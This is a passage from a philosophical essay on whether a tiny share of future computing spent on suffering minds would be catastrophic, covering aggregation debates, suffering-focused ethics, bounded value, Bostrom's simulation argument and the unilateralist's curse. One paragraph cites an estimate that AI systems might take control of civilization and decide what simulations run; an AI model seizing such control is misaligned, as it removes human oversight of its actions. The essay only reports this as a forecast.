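Parfit (1978) answered both of them in *Innumerate Ethics*. People who add up suffering believe only that fifty headaches might be as bad as a migraine, not that they are the same thing. One person can sensibly decide that fifty headaches would be worse than a single migraine, although they never feel all fifty at once. Parfit saw no reason why it should make sense to add up pains at different times but not pains in different lives. If Lewis insists that one person must feel the whole sum, he could equally insist that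 they feel it all at one moment, which would make a lifetime of pain no worse than its worst instant.

Parfit suspected that Lewis had confused the false claim that more people in pain don't make more pain with the moral claim that they don't make the world worse. The moral claim needs a moral argument, and Taurek offered one. He argued that David could prefer his own rescue to that of the five without any moral failing, so their deaths can't be worse than his. Parfit replied that people may prefer the worse of two outcomes when the better one would require too great a sacrifice from them. That permits David to save himself, but it doesn't extend to a rescuer with nothing to lose. Parfit also wrote, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," so a rescuer who saves the five doesn't slight David.

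Parfit seems to have the better argument. But if Lewis were right, past suffering would have no sum either, and the number 10^25 would be irrelevant. All the suffering in history would then be only as much as the one creature that suffered most had felt. A civilization could exceed that much more easily, with a single mind, running on 20 watts, that suffered slightly more.

An intermediate position is that the future would contain far more cases of agony than the past did, and that this is alarming even if nobody adds them together. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (Chapman, 2012) distinguishes reducing the incidence of suffering, by helping five people who each suffer some amount, from reducing suffering itself, by helping one person who suffers five times as much. In these terms, the small-share claim is about incidence.

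Most philosophers with doubts about adding harms object only to adding small ones. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, compares two choices. In one, a rescuer can save one person from death or many from paralysis. In the other, the alternative is to save many people from a mild headache. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis outweigh the death but that no number of headaches does. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained the difference by saying that a lesser harm counts only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed this into a procedure:

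1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help. Someone with nothing at stake has none.
2. Claims compete if the rescuer can't satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
4. A claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim drops out.
5. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest sum of the remaining claims, weighted by strength.

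Tomlin found a problem with the fourth step when groups are mixed. Suppose saving ten people from a mild impairment outweighs saving one from a severe impairment, and a mild impairment is too slight to count against a death. One dying person is then added to each group. If a claim counts only when it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on either side, the ten mild claims no longer count, and the rescuer should switch to the other group, even though both groups gained an equal claim. If each claim is compared only with those on the opposite side, identical claims can count in one group but not in the other. Tomlin thinks both versions lead to deeply counterintuitive judgments. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, defends limited aggregation against a related objection by Joe Horton. Hart accepts that merging groups can reverse which of them the rescuer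 should save, but doesn't think this is devastating.

These difficulties arise when weak claims compete with strong ones. If the 10^25 beings are in agony, their claims are as strong as any, and limited aggregation allows them all to be added up. But it does not allow the minor discomforts of a happy galaxy to outweigh the agony of a smaller number of people. To persuade most philosophers, a defender of the small-share claim should therefore make it about severe suffering.

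Intuition is a poor guide to numbers of this size. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, refers to such evidence and notes that common-sense ethics might be less sensitive to scale than it should be. If a hundredfold increase barely changes people's answers, then the intuition that 10^25 sufferers are no worse than 10^15 is very weak evidence that this is true.

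### Whether happiness elsewhere makes up for it

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering. If the happy and unhappy lives in the example are equally intense and long, the unhappy ones reduce the future's value by one ten-billionth. Classical utilitarians would still want to prevent that misery, which they consider as bad as the same misery anywhere else, but they would call the future superb. Someone would have to give suffering ten billion times as much weight as happiness to reverse that verdict by weighting alone.

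Althaus and Gloor call such a weight a "normative exchange rate". They report that some prominent effective altruists privately expected future happiness to exceed suffering by a million to one. Althaus and Gloor consider that estimate far too high, but their own example, which is meant to test principles rather than to forecast, uses a ratio ten thousand times more favourable.

A good argument supports the classical utilitarian verdict. Someone assigned one of these lives at random would face a one-in-ten-billion chance of misery, which is roughly the chance of dying while driving a few dozen metres. Misery may be worse than death, but most people would surely take the risk for a happy life. The argument's weakness is that no such lottery takes place. A mind deliberately created to suffer never had a chance at one of the happy lives.

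Ordinary opinion gives suffering some extra weight. In a study by Caviola and colleagues, cited by the Center for Reducing Suffering, participants thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. When Bruno Contestabile applies this asymmetry to the World Happiness Report's survey data in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, the world's total turns negative. But even if suffering counted a thousand times as much as happiness, the future in the example would lose only a ten-millionth of its value. Kious, in *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, disputes any extra weight, arguing that suffering, understood as distress at threats to what one cares about, has no special moral significance.

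Suffering-focused writers mostly doubt that any amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, rather than arguing for a higher exchange rate between the two. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) has a chapter titled "Creating Happiness at the Price of Suffering Is Wrong". Gloor has defended a view he calls tranquilism, which holds that a mind free of any craving for change lacks nothing, so adding pleasure wouldn't improve its state. On that view, 10^35 happy lives are no better than an empty galaxy, so they can't offset any misery.

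In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*, Vinding imagines a population in perfect bliss, except that each member briefly feels 99 units of pleasure instead of 100. If the population is large enough, classical utilitarians must approve of creating some utterly hellish lives to supply the missing unit. Suppose, using the numbers from Althaus and Gloor's example, that 10^25 beings each spend a hundred years at −100 units, and that this raises 10^35 others from 99 to 100. The added pleasure outweighs the hundred years of suffering after 32 seconds.

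Similarly, Teo Ajantaival of the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that the "Very Repugnant Conclusion" is a problem for views on which enough good can offset any bad. On this conclusion, any number of wonderful lives would be worse than any number of terrible lives together with enough lives barely worth living.

The opposite view also has an implication that is hard to accept. If only suffering counts, and mild suffering adds up without limit, a vast and nearly perfect paradise whose members each suffer one mild discomfort is worse than a small hell. Vinding agrees that this is unacceptable, and gives extreme suffering absolute priority over mild suffering. He also warns that critics often describe the discomfort in a way that could mean only a dip in pleasure, which isn't suffering.

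Giving agony absolute priority over mild discomfort also has a drawback. Replacing one person's agony with very slightly milder pain for each of a million people seems to make things worse. If the same kind of change is repeated often enough, the agony becomes a mild discomfort felt by an enormous number of people. Someone who denies that mild discomfort can ever outweigh agony must say that, at some step, a barely noticeable reduction in pain matters more than any number of extra victims.

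Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives the most careful argument that some suffering is beyond compensation. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Take any happy population, however large. Adding it to the world makes things worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with it, even if those lives are only slightly bad.
2. Some number of terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.
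3. Replacing the slightly bad lives with that number of terrible ones therefore makes things worse still.
4. The number of terrible lives doesn't depend on the size of the happy population, so no amount of happiness can make up for them.

A classical utilitarian accepts the first step and rejects the second. Mogensen considers what people are committed to if they reject the conclusion, rather than simply endorsing it. The argument also leaves open how bad lives have to be, and how many of them there have to be, before happy lives can't compensate for them. Althaus and Gloor describe their 10^25 beings only as "unhappy", and if that means mildly unhappy, the argument gives no reason to think that 10^35 happy lives can't compensate.

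Under complaint-based views, we assess an outcome by what each individual could object to, rather than starting from a total. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question* retells Scanlon's case of a technician in agony in a transmitter room during the World Cup. Helping him means stopping the broadcast, so millions of viewers would miss some excitement but feel no distress. Most people would stop it, however many were watching. Under Voorhoeve's procedure, each viewer's claim is too weak to count against agony.

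In the future with 10^35 happy beings, the answer on complaint-based views depends on what it would take to prevent the misery. If prevention took nothing from the happy beings, they would have no claims, and their number wouldn't matter. Their number also wouldn't matter if each of them lost a minute of pleasure. If prevention killed them, their claims would be strong, and there would be ten billion happy beings for every sufferer. If it meant that they never existed, many philosophers would say that nobody had a complaint, since people who never exist don't miss anything.

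It also matters whether the happiness depends on the misery. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on keeping one child locked up in filth, and most readers are appalled. Mogensen no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country, that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her, and that rescuing her would destroy the city. Vinding objects, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”*, that destroying a city is bad for reasons besides the lost happiness, and would rather ask whether to create both the city and the child from nothing. Still, part of the horror of Omelas seems to be exploitation. A future civilization kept happy by the work of suffering minds would resemble Omelas, while one in which those minds resulted from an accident around one star would resemble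 Mogensen's version.

### Small flaws in very good futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much can go wrong before a future loses most of its value. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. They conclude that on most plausible moral views, a very narrow range of futures would qualify, though suffering is only one of the reasons.

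In their simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. With five factors drawn at random, the average score on each is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03. One very low score is enough to make the whole product very low. This model doesn't settle the case of the 10^25, because someone still has to decide how to score "freedom from suffering". The future gets 0.9999999999 on that factor if it is scored by share, but it might get close to 0 if it is scored by the number of victims.

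The more relevant result is about views on which value has an upper limit, so that additional goods matter less and less. Many people think that a future of a hundred billion free and happy people would already be close to ideal, and that spreading such people across the galaxies wouldn't make it billions of times better. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that on such views, a great deal depends on when one subtracts the bads.

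Suppose that x units of good have a value of x / (1 + x), which approaches 1 as x grows, and that x units of bad have the negative of that value. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the first future has 9 net units and scores 0.90, while the second scores 0.83. If we apply the formula to good and bad separately, the first future scores 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, about half as much as the second. Increasing its good from 10 units to 100 would add only 0.08 to its score, while the one unit of bad subtracts 0.50 however much good there is.

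Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate treatment more natural. Under it, a civilization using all 10^22 stars within reach would fail to be mostly great if it devoted one star system's worth of resources, or one part in 10^22, to bad things. They compare this to the world today spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent of its $400 trillion in wealth on bad things, although the correct figure is about four millionths of a cent.

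One part in 10^22 is a trillion times smaller than the share in Althaus and Gloor's example. On this view, the misery of 10^25 beings would be almost as bad as possible and the happiness of 10^35 almost as good as possible, so the two would nearly cancel and the future would be worth about as much as extinction. If there were no limit to how bad things could get, the future would be worse than extinction. A tiny share of suffering could therefore ruin a future even if a unit of suffering counted for no more than a unit of happiness.

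Subtracting first avoids this, but it has a strange consequence that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". If a million galaxies of misery exactly balance some larger number of galaxies of happiness, that future is worth no more than extinction, but adding one happy solar system makes it mostly great.

The bounded views that reach these verdicts have to limit the value of the difference humanity makes, because the universe is so large that a limit on its total value would hardly affect our decisions. But a limit on humanity's contribution can favour one option over another even when the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. This is a serious defect, so the result about one part in 10^22 is weaker than it looks.

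Without any limit, suffering on this scale makes little difference to the total. If all 10^35 happy beings were one percent less happy, a classical utilitarian would count the loss as a hundred million times worse than the misery of the 10^25 suffering beings. Some readers will revise their intuitions in response, and others will reject classical utilitarianism.

### Catastrophic, or worse than extinction

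An event can be a catastrophe without making the future worse than extinction. A war that killed one percent of humanity would be a catastrophe even if the other 99 percent went on to flourish. A classical utilitarian can therefore call the creation of 10^25 miserable beings the worst event in history so far and still prefer the future that contains it to extinction.

In its discussion of s-risks, 80,000 Hours thinks the future may well contain vastly more suffering than Earth's past, especially if there are many more individuals, but that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. "More suffering than in all of history" therefore does not by itself mean a future not worth having.

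Existential catastrophe is a third category. Greaves considers defining it as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value is whatever an immediate and painless extinction would take away. On the total view, the event in the example destroys a ten-billionth of it, so it doesn't qualify. Greaves notes that extinction is a sensible benchmark only if it would be enormously bad. People who give very high priority to reducing suffering may disagree that it would be, and would then need another benchmark.

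If some suffering is beyond compensation, then even the best futures seem worse than extinction when they contain enough of it. Mogensen considers this the view's most serious drawback. Vinding replies that the view only concerns how terrible lives compare with happy ones, so someone who holds it can also believe that killing and violating rights are very bad. Humanity might also abolish suffering, or prevent more than it causes. And if sentient life evolved again after an extinction, hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering might follow. Simon Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2021) adds that classical utilitarians are in a similar position, because their theory implies that killing everyone would be right if happier beings replaced them.

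Many people are unsure which of these views is right, and it is hard to decide what to do under that uncertainty. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option, which probably leads to a modest utopia, with an ambitious one that has a 70 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. They divide their credence equally between three views, including one on which the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If we scale the views so that the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on each, that view dominates the result, and the ambitious option comes out far worse than extinction. Under another scaling, the ambitious option comes out well ahead of the safe one. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which scaling is correct.

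### Past suffering as the measure

New suffering does not become morally different when it exceeds the total of Earth's past suffering, because that total is an accident of natural history. If animals had evolved 250 million years later, the total might be half as large, but the misery of 10^25 future beings would be just as bad.

The total suffering in history also grows over time. People now add about 8 billion life-years annually, or 0.2 to 0.4 percent of all human experience so far. If a civilization used the Sun's whole output to run human-like minds for a year, that year would account for nearly all human-like experience up to then. "More than all the suffering in history" would then mean something quite different from what it means now, so a definition of s-risk that uses this comparison has to specify the date up to which history is counted.

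The historical total is also much too strict a test for catastrophe. The Second World War was a catastrophe, though it contained a minute part of past suffering. Exceeding the total is at most a sufficient condition, and it is appealing because it requires so few assumptions. Anyone who thinks that the atrocities, plagues and famines of the past were terrible, and that the same suffering would be as terrible again, should accept that a future with as much suffering as all of them combined would contain something terrible.

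Someone could answer that history was worth it on balance, and that a future with as much suffering might be too. Guy Kahane's *Was evolution worth it?* (2022) argues that, once we count the animals that suffered during evolution, the world was probably at an "enormous axiological deficit" when humans appeared, with the bad far outweighing the good. Even if Kahane is wrong, the comparison with the past is not quite fair, because most people who suffered then also had better days, while the smallest break-even fractions come from assuming minds that only suffer. If good experiences can compensate for suffering within one life but not across lives, the future suffering would be worse than the past suffering even if the totals were equal.

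Counting animals makes the biggest difference to the comparison. The table compares the 10^25 unhappy beings with each total for past experience, assuming that these beings are human-like and that every past moment counts as equally intense suffering.

| What counts in the past | Past total, in human life-years | New suffering ÷ past total, after one year | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
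| Humans only | 2 to 3.7 × 10^12 | 3 to 5 trillion | 300 to 500 trillion |
| Vertebrates, by neurons | 2 to 6 × 10^20 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 1.7 to 5 million |
| All animals, by neurons | 1 to 8 × 10^21 | 1,250 to 10,000 | 125,000 to 1 million |
| All animals, by the square root of neurons | 3 × 10^25 | 0.3 | 33 |
| All animals, each equal to one human | 5 × 10^29 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |

If every animal counts as much as a human, the suffering in Althaus and Gloor's example doesn't exceed past suffering, even if the 10^25 beings suffer for a century. The example therefore wouldn't be an s-risk under the older definition, which requires far more suffering than Earth has seen so far. People who give worms and mites this much weight think the past was much worse than other people do, but they have no reason to think the misery of 10^25 human-like beings is any less bad.

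The comparison with "all the suffering in history" can also mislead people who don't usually think about animals, because the phrase brings to mind wars, slavery and disease. By neuron count, humans account for no more than a few billionths of past experience. A future could therefore contain a hundred million times the suffering in human history and still fall short of the total that includes animals.

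## From what is possible to what is likely

A small break-even fraction means that a civilization could exceed past suffering with very little of its computing, but not that it is likely to. Repainting the Eiffel Tower pink would take roughly a millionth of the paint the world makes in a year, but the tower isn't pink because few people want it to be and one authority decides its color. Similarly, the likelihood of future suffering depends on how many users would run suffering minds, on purpose or by accident, and whether anyone could stop them.

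### Bostrom's three possibilities

Bostrom's simulation argument reasons from cheap computing to what civilizations do with it. It concerns "ancestor-simulations", which rerun a civilization's own history with conscious people in it. Bostrom uses three quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that become "posthuman", meaning that they acquire most of the technology that physics allows.
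- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor-simulations, or contain individuals who want to and can afford many.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.

If every history contains the same number of people, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The 1 stands for the original history. Suppose one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, one in a thousand of those is interested in running simulations, and each of these runs a million, which Bradbury's star-powered computer could finish in under a minute. The product is 100, so 100 of every 101 people would live in simulations.

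Since N_I could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Almost no civilization becomes posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization runs a significant number of ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three possibilities in his simulation argument. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives the third a "substantial probability" but no number, and says that many people who find one of the three obvious are overconfident.

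In the second possibility, civilizations could rerun history using almost none of their computing power, but don't. That would be only partly reassuring, because a civilization with no interest in its ancestors could still create other minds that suffer.

### What would keep the share below 10^-13

Matching all the suffering in human history within a year would take 2 × 10^-13 of the computing that the Sun's output could power. A civilization that kept the share of its computing spent on suffering minds at 10^-13 would stay just below that, with about 1.9 trillion minds in constant suffering. If users have equal amounts of computing, this share is the fraction of users who run such minds multiplied by the fraction of their computing they devote to them. The share would reach 10^-13 if one user in a billion, equivalent to eight people in today's world population, devoted a ten-thousandth of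 their computing to such minds.

If more people were willing, the civilization would need rules. If one user in a million would give a tenth of their computing to such minds, for example, enforcement would have to stop all but one in a million of those users. No police force comes close to that, but a civilization might if its computers inspected every program before running it.

Bostrom describes the same two conditions. For his second possibility to hold, virtually all posthuman civilizations must either lack individuals with the interest and resources to run the simulations, or have laws that reliably stop them. A shared moral objection to the suffering in simulations wouldn't be enough without an effective ban. He isn't sure the objection would arise, since people mostly value the existence of the human race despite its suffering. He also considers that posthumans might lose interest,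 because they might have nothing to learn from rerunning history and could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the reward centres of their brains.

Self-interest might also restrain them. A civilization that runs simulations has some reason to suspect that it lives in one, and its own simulators might shut it down if it used too much computing power. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2020) argues that civilizations must account for this risk, and that it gives them a reason to doubt that simulations are worth creating. But the risk would deter only civilizations that took it seriously, and perhaps only from projects large enough for the simulators to mind.

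The philosopher Bradford Saad thinks that if advanced civilizations generally refrain from running large simulations with conscious minds, they probably have centralized control or near-universal compliance with some agreement. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) gives a 60 percent chance that such simulations become feasible if nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do, he gives a 25 percent chance that they don't run on a large scale. He attributes only 5 of those 25 percentage points to a universally enforced ban, and another 15 to AI systems that take control and choose not to run the simulations. His figures imply about a 45 percent chance that conscious simulations run on a large scale, given the same condition about technological progress.

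Saad defines a large scale as at least thousands of simulations, each modelling at least tens of thousands of minds. At the low end that is ten million minds, which would need 370,000 years of constant suffering to match the total for human history. So his 45 percent includes futures that stay far below that total.

### Whether someone will

A common reply is that with so many potential users, someone is bound to do it. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) uses this reasoning in discussing the simulation hypothesis: even if some of our descendants decline to simulate conscious minds, "surely many still will".

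Suppose ten billion users share the Sun's output equally. Each then has enough power for 1.9 × 10^15 minds, and could match the suffering in human history within a year by using 0.2 percent of it. If each of N users does this with probability p, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance that a given user does it this year | Chance that at least one of ten billion does |
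| --- | --- |
| 10^-12 | 1 percent |
| 10^-11 | 10 percent |
| 10^-10 | 63 percent |
| 10^-9 | 99.995 percent |

The problem gets worse over time. If the users face the same choice every year for a million years, p has to be below 10^-18 a year to keep the total probability under 1 percent.

The users needn't be cruel. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the formula to agents who all want what is best for everyone but misjudge a project's value by a random amount. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s, but it took only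 one. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859, and rabbits became the country's most reviled pest.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that agents who know others could act should demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, each of four agents should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value at more than 1, instead of more than 0. A higher threshold like this would restrain well-meaning users, but not cruel or indifferent ones.

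The weak point in the argument that someone will run programs that suffer is its assumption that users act independently. Members of one civilization share laws, hardware and theories of consciousness. Suppose there are ten billion users and a 50 percent chance that every computer blocks such programs. If they aren't blocked, each user has a one-in-a-billion chance of running them. The probability that someone does is then about 50 percent, and a thousand times as many users wouldn't raise it above that. Putting the average chance per user, 5 × 10^-10, into the formula for independent users would give 99.3 percent.

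Suppose instead that a single authority controls all the computing and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding to run suffering minds. The probability of suffering on this scale falls from near certainty to 0.1 percent, but the authority could use all the computing for it. With independent users and a p of one in a billion, ten users on average would run suffering minds, each adding one human history's worth of suffering. An authority that used the Sun's whole output for a year would add about five trillion human histories' worth. Multiplied by the one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected amount is five billion, compared with ten for independent users. Central control can therefore make suffering on this scale much less likely and still raise the expected total.

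Dividing the authority would help. If ten council members must all agree, and each independently has a one in ten chance of agreeing, the chance of approval is 10^-10. But the council can veto only what it recognizes as suffering, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that one mistaken member can also veto something good.

### Suffering that nobody intends

Tomasik expects much of the danger to come from projects that aren't meant to cause suffering. For example, he suggests that settlers might make other planets habitable and fill them with wildlife, or send capsules of living cells to other stars, and most of the resulting animals would die young. He thinks this matters less than computing, because making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years and digital minds wouldn't need a habitable planet.

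Simulated nature could be far larger. A superintelligent AI that wanted to know how common aliens are might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, and scientists might simulate organisms that never existed. Drescher estimates that replaying animal evolution neuron by neuron would take about three weeks of the Sun's energy output. If the simulated animals felt what the originals did, one such experiment would contain about as much suffering as all of animal history. Tomasik also imagines AI systems in a conflict simulating possible battles in enough detail that the simulated participants can suffer.

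His third worry is "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that work so much like the pain systems in our brains that we would say they suffer. Programs that learn from reward and punishment are the obvious candidates. If suffering subroutines were useful, a civilization might run them throughout its computers without anyone choosing to create a mind.

Saad adds games whose characters have become conscious without the players knowing, and virtual workers kept anxious and focused because it makes them productive. He gives a 40 percent chance that, if conscious simulations become feasible, people will run them on a large scale while believing that they are not conscious.

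Tomasik puts the probability that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces at roughly 70 percent. This is his personal judgement, not the output of a model. It counts only suffering, and he accepts that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too. The estimate also covers any net increase in suffering, which is a weaker condition than exceeding all past suffering.

Humans might reduce suffering by colonizing a region before a crueller civilization does. Tomasik considers a case where colonization guided by human values causes half as much suffering as colonization by aliens, but has a 50 percent chance that human values stop guiding the process and the result is as bad as with aliens. The expected suffering is then 75 percent of the alien amount. Colonizing therefore reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise take the region is above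 75 percent, and he thinks it is hard to be that confident.

### Happiness is just as cheap

Most people avoid suffering themselves and would spare others if it took little effort. A mind in useless agony also wastes computing that its owner could sell or use. Saad suggests that researchers could replace the animals in painful experiments with simulated ones that feel nothing, or feel only pleasure. Tomasik accepts that most people would support redesigning a routine process if they learned that it involved suffering and could change it without losing much. He is less hopeful when the sacrifice is larger, since many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

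The 73 terawatts that could produce as much suffering in a year as all of human history could instead give 3.67 trillion minds a year of bliss. Saad thinks much of the future's expected positive value lies in large virtual paradises. Since nearly everyone seeks pleasant experiences and hardly anyone seeks agony, a civilization might well give happy minds a billion times as much computing as suffering ones.

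That is a good reason to expect more happiness than suffering, but not to expect less suffering than in the past. Suppose a civilization uses 1 percent of the Sun's output for minds that it intends to be happy, and one in ten billion of them goes wrong and spends the year in agony. Those failed minds would use 10^-12 of the Sun's output, five times the share needed to match all the suffering in human history. To stay below the historical total, the civilization would have to keep failures under one in fifty billion. Engineers do achieve such rates in some hardware, such as hard drives, which manufacturers commonly rate at less than one unreadable bit in a hundred trillion. But a drive can detect a bad bit, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a program is in pain.

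### If we are simulated ourselves

If a star can rerun history in a fraction of a second, our own history may be a rerun. Tomasik uses this possibility against people who think that the far future matters astronomically more than the present. Tomasik compares L, the expected value of acting for the far future, with S, the expected value of helping in the short term:

L / S = (T × D) / (E/N + F)

| Symbol | Meaning | Tomasik's estimate |
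| --- | --- | --- |
| T | how much more it matters to influence a unit of future digital experience than a unit of present experience | 10^4 |
| D | discount for how much harder it is to affect the far future reliably | 10^-3 |
| E/N | experience on Earth over the next century or two, divided by all the experience that an average civilization will later run | perhaps below 10^-30 |
| F | share of that later experience spent in detailed simulations of planets about to colonize space | 10^-6 |

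If nobody runs such simulations, F is zero and the ratio is 10^31. With Tomasik's value for F, the ratio falls to 10^7, and the size of the future, N, has almost no effect on it. This is because a larger future gives people on an original planet more to influence but also contains more simulated planets, and most of those simulations probably end before any far future begins. On Tomasik's figures, only about one in 10^24 people in our apparent position lives on an original planet. Short-term help also works in every simulated copy of our planet that runs for a few decades.

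By this calculation, the far future is still ten million times as important. Tomasik expects it to remain more important, but by a much smaller factor. F is very uncertain, and he thinks it could be close to 1 or below 10^-15, which would make the ratio about 10 or more than 10^16. With his values of T and D, the far future is more important even if nearly all computing goes to simulated planets, so those values deserve as much doubt as F.

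One reply is that simulations might last long enough to have far futures of their own. Tomasik answers that most programs are short-lived, and that a civilization can't simulate more experience than its own computers can run. Bostrom similarly thinks simulators might stop simulated civilizations from using too much computing, so that most civilizations would live in simulations without running any themselves.

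Another reply is to bet that we are original rather than simulated, since our choices would then matter so much. Tomasik thinks this might work for someone who identifies with a single copy. But if all the copies of a person make the same choice, helping in the short term has astronomical effects too. His argument is much weaker for people who think that near-identical copies count as little more than one. Doubting that simulated people are conscious doesn't weaken it much, because the same doubt applies to most minds in the far future.

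Philosophers also disagree about what evidence would show that we are simulated. Bostrom holds that if we ran ancestor-simulations, we would have to conclude that we live in one. Thomas (2024) offers a new argument in *Simulation Expectation* that we probably live in a simulation, but rejects the common assumption that finding many simulations must make this more likely.

All this concerns what people here can change, not how much suffering the future holds. If we live in a simulation, the civilization running it would still have the rest of its computing power. We would also know that at least one civilization had been willing to create a world with this much suffering.

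### Small shares and small probabilities

Newberry imagines a very sceptical reader who gives humanity a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the Solar System. Even this reader can expect about 10^23 future lives. Staying on Earth would provide only about 10^14, a billionth of that total, and the rest depend on settling the Solar System.

The trillionth of resources that goes to digital minds matters less, because it adds only a thousandth to the number of lives. This follows from Newberry asking the reader to assume that digital lives use resources a billion times as efficiently as biological ones. But a thousandth of 10^23 is still 10^20 digital lives, or 10^22 life-years at a hundred years each, which is more than all animal history weighted by neurons. If one in a million of those lives consisted entirely of suffering, the expected suffering would be about 2,700 times the total for human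 history. The efficiency figure implies machines a thousand times as efficient as brains, but even if they were only as efficient as brains, the expected suffering would be nearly three times the human total.

These are averages, and in 9,999 of the reader's 10,000 futures almost none of the digital lives exist. Many people object to basing decisions on the one remaining future. The usual illustration is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for five dollars and claims to control the fate of a huge number of people. However improbable the claim is, the stranger can name a number so large that paying has the higher expected value.

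Robin Hanson responded that such claims become less credible as the number grows, because N people can't each have sole control over all N. If the probability falls in proportion to 1/N, a larger number no longer raises the expected value. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that someone who reasoned this way might have to reject a claim of enormous influence however strong the evidence for it. Tomasik regards concern for the far future as a very mild case of the mugging, because the probabilities involved are vastly higher than the probability that the stranger's claim is true.

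A more practical objection is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities. With ten billion independent users, a chance of 10^-12 per user gives an overall chance of 1 percent, while 10^-9 gives near certainty, and no evidence available today could distinguish the two. It is also unclear which actions help. On many far-future questions, Tomasik is only about 53 percent confident of doing good instead of harm.

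Ignoring every probability below some threshold avoids the mugging but creates another problem. If the threshold were just above one in a billion, each of the ten billion users could ignore their own chance of causing the suffering, although together they would almost certainly cause it. Rejecting thresholds causes a problem too. Someone who starts with a guaranteed prize, and always accepts a 1 percent lower chance of winning in return for a prize a million times as large, will have only about a one in 500 million chance of winning anything after 2,000 trades.

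But a small share of computing is different from a small probability. If a civilization were certain to run suffering minds on 10^-12 of the Sun's output, it would produce more suffering within three months than has occurred in human history, and this conclusion doesn't depend on multiplying by a tiny probability.
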